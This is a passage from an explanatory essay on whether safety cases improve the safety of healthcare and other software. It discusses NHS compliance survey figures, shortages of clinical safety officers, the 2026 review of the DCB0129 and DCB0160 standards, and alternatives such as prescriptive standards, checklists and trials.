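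In a later study, *Stakeholder perceptions of the safety and assurance of artificial intelligence in healthcare*, Sujan, White and colleagues (2022) interviewed 26 people in 2019: 4 former intensive care patients and 13 staff from one English hospital, 5 technology developers and 4 regulators. The interviews covered three ways of giving insulin in intensive care. In one, a nurse checks about 70 pieces of information and adjusts the pump by hand. In another, the pump reads barcodes and programs itself. In the third, it also adjusts the dose in response to the patient's blood sugar.

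Some people in every group thought AI could reduce errors. The team also concluded that developers need to know more about existing safety standards. Some interviewees assumed that any technology in use must be safe, and one patient said that people trust whatever the NHS approves. Interviews like these can show what people expect of safety assurance, but not whether it works.

### Why nobody has run a trial

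A trial that counted accidents would have to be very large. Suppose 1 system in 100 has a serious accident each year and safety cases halve this rate. At the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, a trial would need about 4,700 system-years in each group. That means following more than 900 systems with safety cases, and as many without, for five years. Companies are also unlikely to pay for two kinds of safety assurance on one product so that researchers can compare them.

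Habli, Alexander and Hawkins want researchers to study *how* safety cases might help, since the intermediate steps are easier to observe than accidents. They sketch a study of aircraft software in which one group writes a safety case in GSN, another keeps a detailed hazard log, and a third produces the documents required by DO-178C, an aviation software standard. The researchers would first check whether the engineers better understood how software failures contribute to hazards, then whether safety events caused by software fell over five years.

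They suggest the results might depend on the system, though nobody has tested this. For example, a clearer argument might make very little difference to conventional software for an aircraft's wheel brakes, but reduce safety events for software that autonomously steers an unmanned aircraft around an airport.

They also say safety cases might work by making engineers think harder about their own systems. If so, having AI draft them could remove most of the benefit, which is another reason to find out how safety cases help before automating them.

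### How many NHS tools have a safety case?

A safety case has to be written before it can improve a decision. For *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards* (2025), Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations in England, including hospital trusts, ambulance trusts and the boards that plan local services. They asked how many digital tools each organisation used, and how many of those tools had the two safety cases that the NHS standards call for, one from the maker and one from the organisation using the tool.

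Of the 239 organisations, 204 replied, and 178 of them reported a total of 14,747 tools in use. A tool used by ten organisations counts ten times, because each organisation needs its own safety case for it.

| Safety cases on record | Share of tools |
|---|---|
| Both | 17.3% |
| Maker's only | 8.7% |
| User organisation's only | 4.6% |
| Neither | 70.1% |

(The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because some organisations answered only some of the questions.)

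Full compliance is possible. Thirteen organisations reported both safety cases for every tool, and the largest of these used 50 tools.

The organisations reported these figures themselves and seem to have counted very differently. Some trusts reported 3 tools and others more than 1,000. One counted only its five main patient record systems. The survey also gives a minor clerical program the same weight as a prescribing system, so the 70% figure measures the share of tools, not the share of risk. The researchers did not check the quality of the safety cases. They say that some are barely adapted templates, copies from other organisations, or documents that nobody updated after the software changed.

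Many of the tools are old, and a council of clinical safety officers has argued that a system that has run for years without trouble is probably less risky. Oskrochi and colleagues disagree, and give examples of faults that stayed hidden. An error in one version of QRISK2, a calculator for the risk of heart disease, lasted from 2009 to 2016 and affected at least 260,000 people. Problems with the national breast screening system lasted nine years and affected 122,000 women.

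The people who thought the Nimrod was "safe anyway" reasoned much as the council does. The council may be right about the average system, since many faults show up in the first few years. Its argument is weakest for software that gives slightly wrong advice, because a heart attack after a low risk score looks like bad luck. The examples also don't prove that a safety case would have found these faults.

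The survey did not compare incidents between tools with and without safety cases. Such a comparison would be hard to interpret anyway, because a hospital that writes good safety cases probably also trains its staff better and reports more of its incidents. Its tools could therefore appear safer or more dangerous than they are.

### Too few reviewers

In a follow-up paper, *Unfit for the future?* (BMJ Innovations, August 2026), Roy-Highley and colleagues looked for the causes of low compliance. They analysed written comments from the survey and unpublished figures on how many hours clinical safety officers work. According to BMJ Group's *Due to lack of safety architecture to support envisaged digital transformation*, they found four causes that reinforce one another: people misunderstand the standards, organisations oversee the work poorly, the assurance process is ineffective, and managers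 treat the safety officer's role as an addition to someone's existing job.

NHS trusts had the equivalent of 1.3 full-time safety officers on average. The original survey found an average of 107 tools per trust, or about 82 per full-time officer, which leaves less than three days per tool in a working year of 220 days. The outside review of DeepMind's safety case took about four person-months. Most hospital software is much simpler than a frontier AI model, but three days is very little for a tool that recommends treatment. The actual time per tool is probably even shorter, because the comments suggested that the reported hours were too high.

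Training is also short. Oskrochi and colleagues report that officers typically qualify after 9 to 12 hours of instruction, much of it online. Yet they may have to tell a senior manager to delay a purchase, which takes confidence as well as knowledge of both the software and the ward. In 2008, Kelly described a similar weakness in other industries, where he said the skills to challenge a safety case were too often missing.

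Simply requiring more safety cases could therefore make matters worse. If each officer had to write or check twice as many in the same hours, more organisations would copy a template and file it.

### The 2026 review of the NHS standards

NHS England consulted the public on DCB0129 and DCB0160 between 29 June and 11 September 2026. It had held 11 focus groups in 2025 with makers, healthcare providers, safety officers and other experts. All the groups wanted to keep the requirements mandatory, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. They concluded that no existing standard could replace the two, but that the rules deal poorly with AI and enforcement is too weak. Stricter requirements for riskier products had wide support.

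This shows that people who work with the standards want to improve rather than abolish them. It is weaker evidence that the standards make patients safer, partly because some participants do this work for a living. NHS England credits the standards with helping to identify and reduce clinical risks, but gives no figures.

For now, NHS bodies must also only "have regard to" the standards, a weaker legal duty than "mandatory" suggests. Parliament has changed the law so that future versions can require organisations to comply and can also apply to IT suppliers. HTN's *National review opens to inform revision of digital clinical safety standards* reports that the government plans to abolish NHS England, so another body may have to finish the work.

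The consultation asks whether safety officers need protected time, and whether people who are not registered health or care professionals should be able to do the job. It also asks how to deal with old systems. One option is to relax the requirements for software that is "proven in use". *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* criticises a similar route in IEC 61508, an international safety standard, as too weak. If the NHS adopts this option, it should at least require evidence that someone looked for hidden errors, since years of use without complaints would not have exposed the error in QRISK2.

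*My submission to the national review of clinical risk management standards* (Flashman, 2026) summarises the consultation response of Clive Flashman, chief digital officer of the charity Patient Safety Learning. He argues that the standards are the right instrument, but that organisations have reduced them to paperwork for procurement. He proposes involving patients, feeding digital safety incidents into the NHS's national system for learning from such events, and giving safety officers more time, authority and protection. Mawson (2026), in *How tick-box compliance risks patients’ lives*, also sees box-ticking among both the makers and the users of health software. Mawson is a safety officer who runs a consultancy in the field, so he has close experience of the problem but also a financial interest in the remedy.

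In the survey, about three quarters of tools had no maker's safety case on record, and one organisation said it does not ask for one when it buys software. A specialist quoted in Digital Health News' *NHS trusts warned that ‘legacy debt’ could pose patient safety risk* (2025) compares this to buying a house without a survey. Flashman's description may fit the safety cases that exist, but the survey suggests that having no safety case is the more common problem. His proposal on incidents could also provide some of the data researchers need to find out whether safety cases reduce harm.

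### What else could the money buy?

A safety case uses money and attention that could go to other safety work. After the Nimrod crash, consultancy fees for the aircraft's second safety case came to more than £3 million, according to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* describes a "paperwork culture", in which employees spend their time writing elaborate arguments that a system is safe, and little of it making the system safe. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins point out that the useful question is whether safety cases work better than the alternatives, and where.

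**Prescriptive standards** tell engineers exactly what to do. In 2010, Wassyng and colleagues argued for detailed standards of this kind for each type of product. An inspector can check a rule quickly, and a safety case author can't argue it away. The Nimrod would have immediately failed a rule against putting fuel lines near very hot pipes without fire protection. But someone has to know how a product fails before writing the rule. For example, experts disagree about the right treatment for sepsis, so nobody can write a complete rulebook for software that recommends treatment. A rule could still forbid a few obviously dangerous doses.

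**Checklists** take much less work. Asking "Has anything happened since the last kidney test that could have harmed the kidneys?" takes seconds and would have caught the dabigatran error. But a checklist helps only with problems its author thought of, and busy staff can tick a box without checking.

Clinical trials measure what happens in practice. A safety case based on accuracy alone could easily have missed the Copenhagen result, in which good software did not significantly help dispatchers. Sujan and colleagues note that few evaluations of healthcare AI are done in real-world settings, and that those few generally find less improvement than tests on past data had suggested. But trials are poor at detecting rare harms, and their results may not apply to the next version of the software.

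A hospital can use all of these together. A trial provides evidence for a safety case, and a hazard analysis can supply questions for a checklist. The hospital still needs a reason to believe that a trial done elsewhere applies to its own patients, and the safety case is a good place to explain that reason.

Not every tool needs a long safety argument. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins describe the McDermid Square, a rule of thumb from a British defence standard. The less familiar the problem and the solution are, the more argument, evidence and independent review a system needs. By this rule, a program that sends appointment reminders might need only a checklist, while an AI that recommends sepsis treatment would need a full safety case and outside reviewers. The rule is sensible, but it has not been tested.

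It would also make better use of the safety officers' time. Suppose 60 of an officer's 82 tools are simple enough to assess in a day each. That leaves 160 working days for the other 22, or about seven per tool instead of less than three. The officer would have to choose the 60 carefully, because even a program that only summarises consultations can be dangerous.
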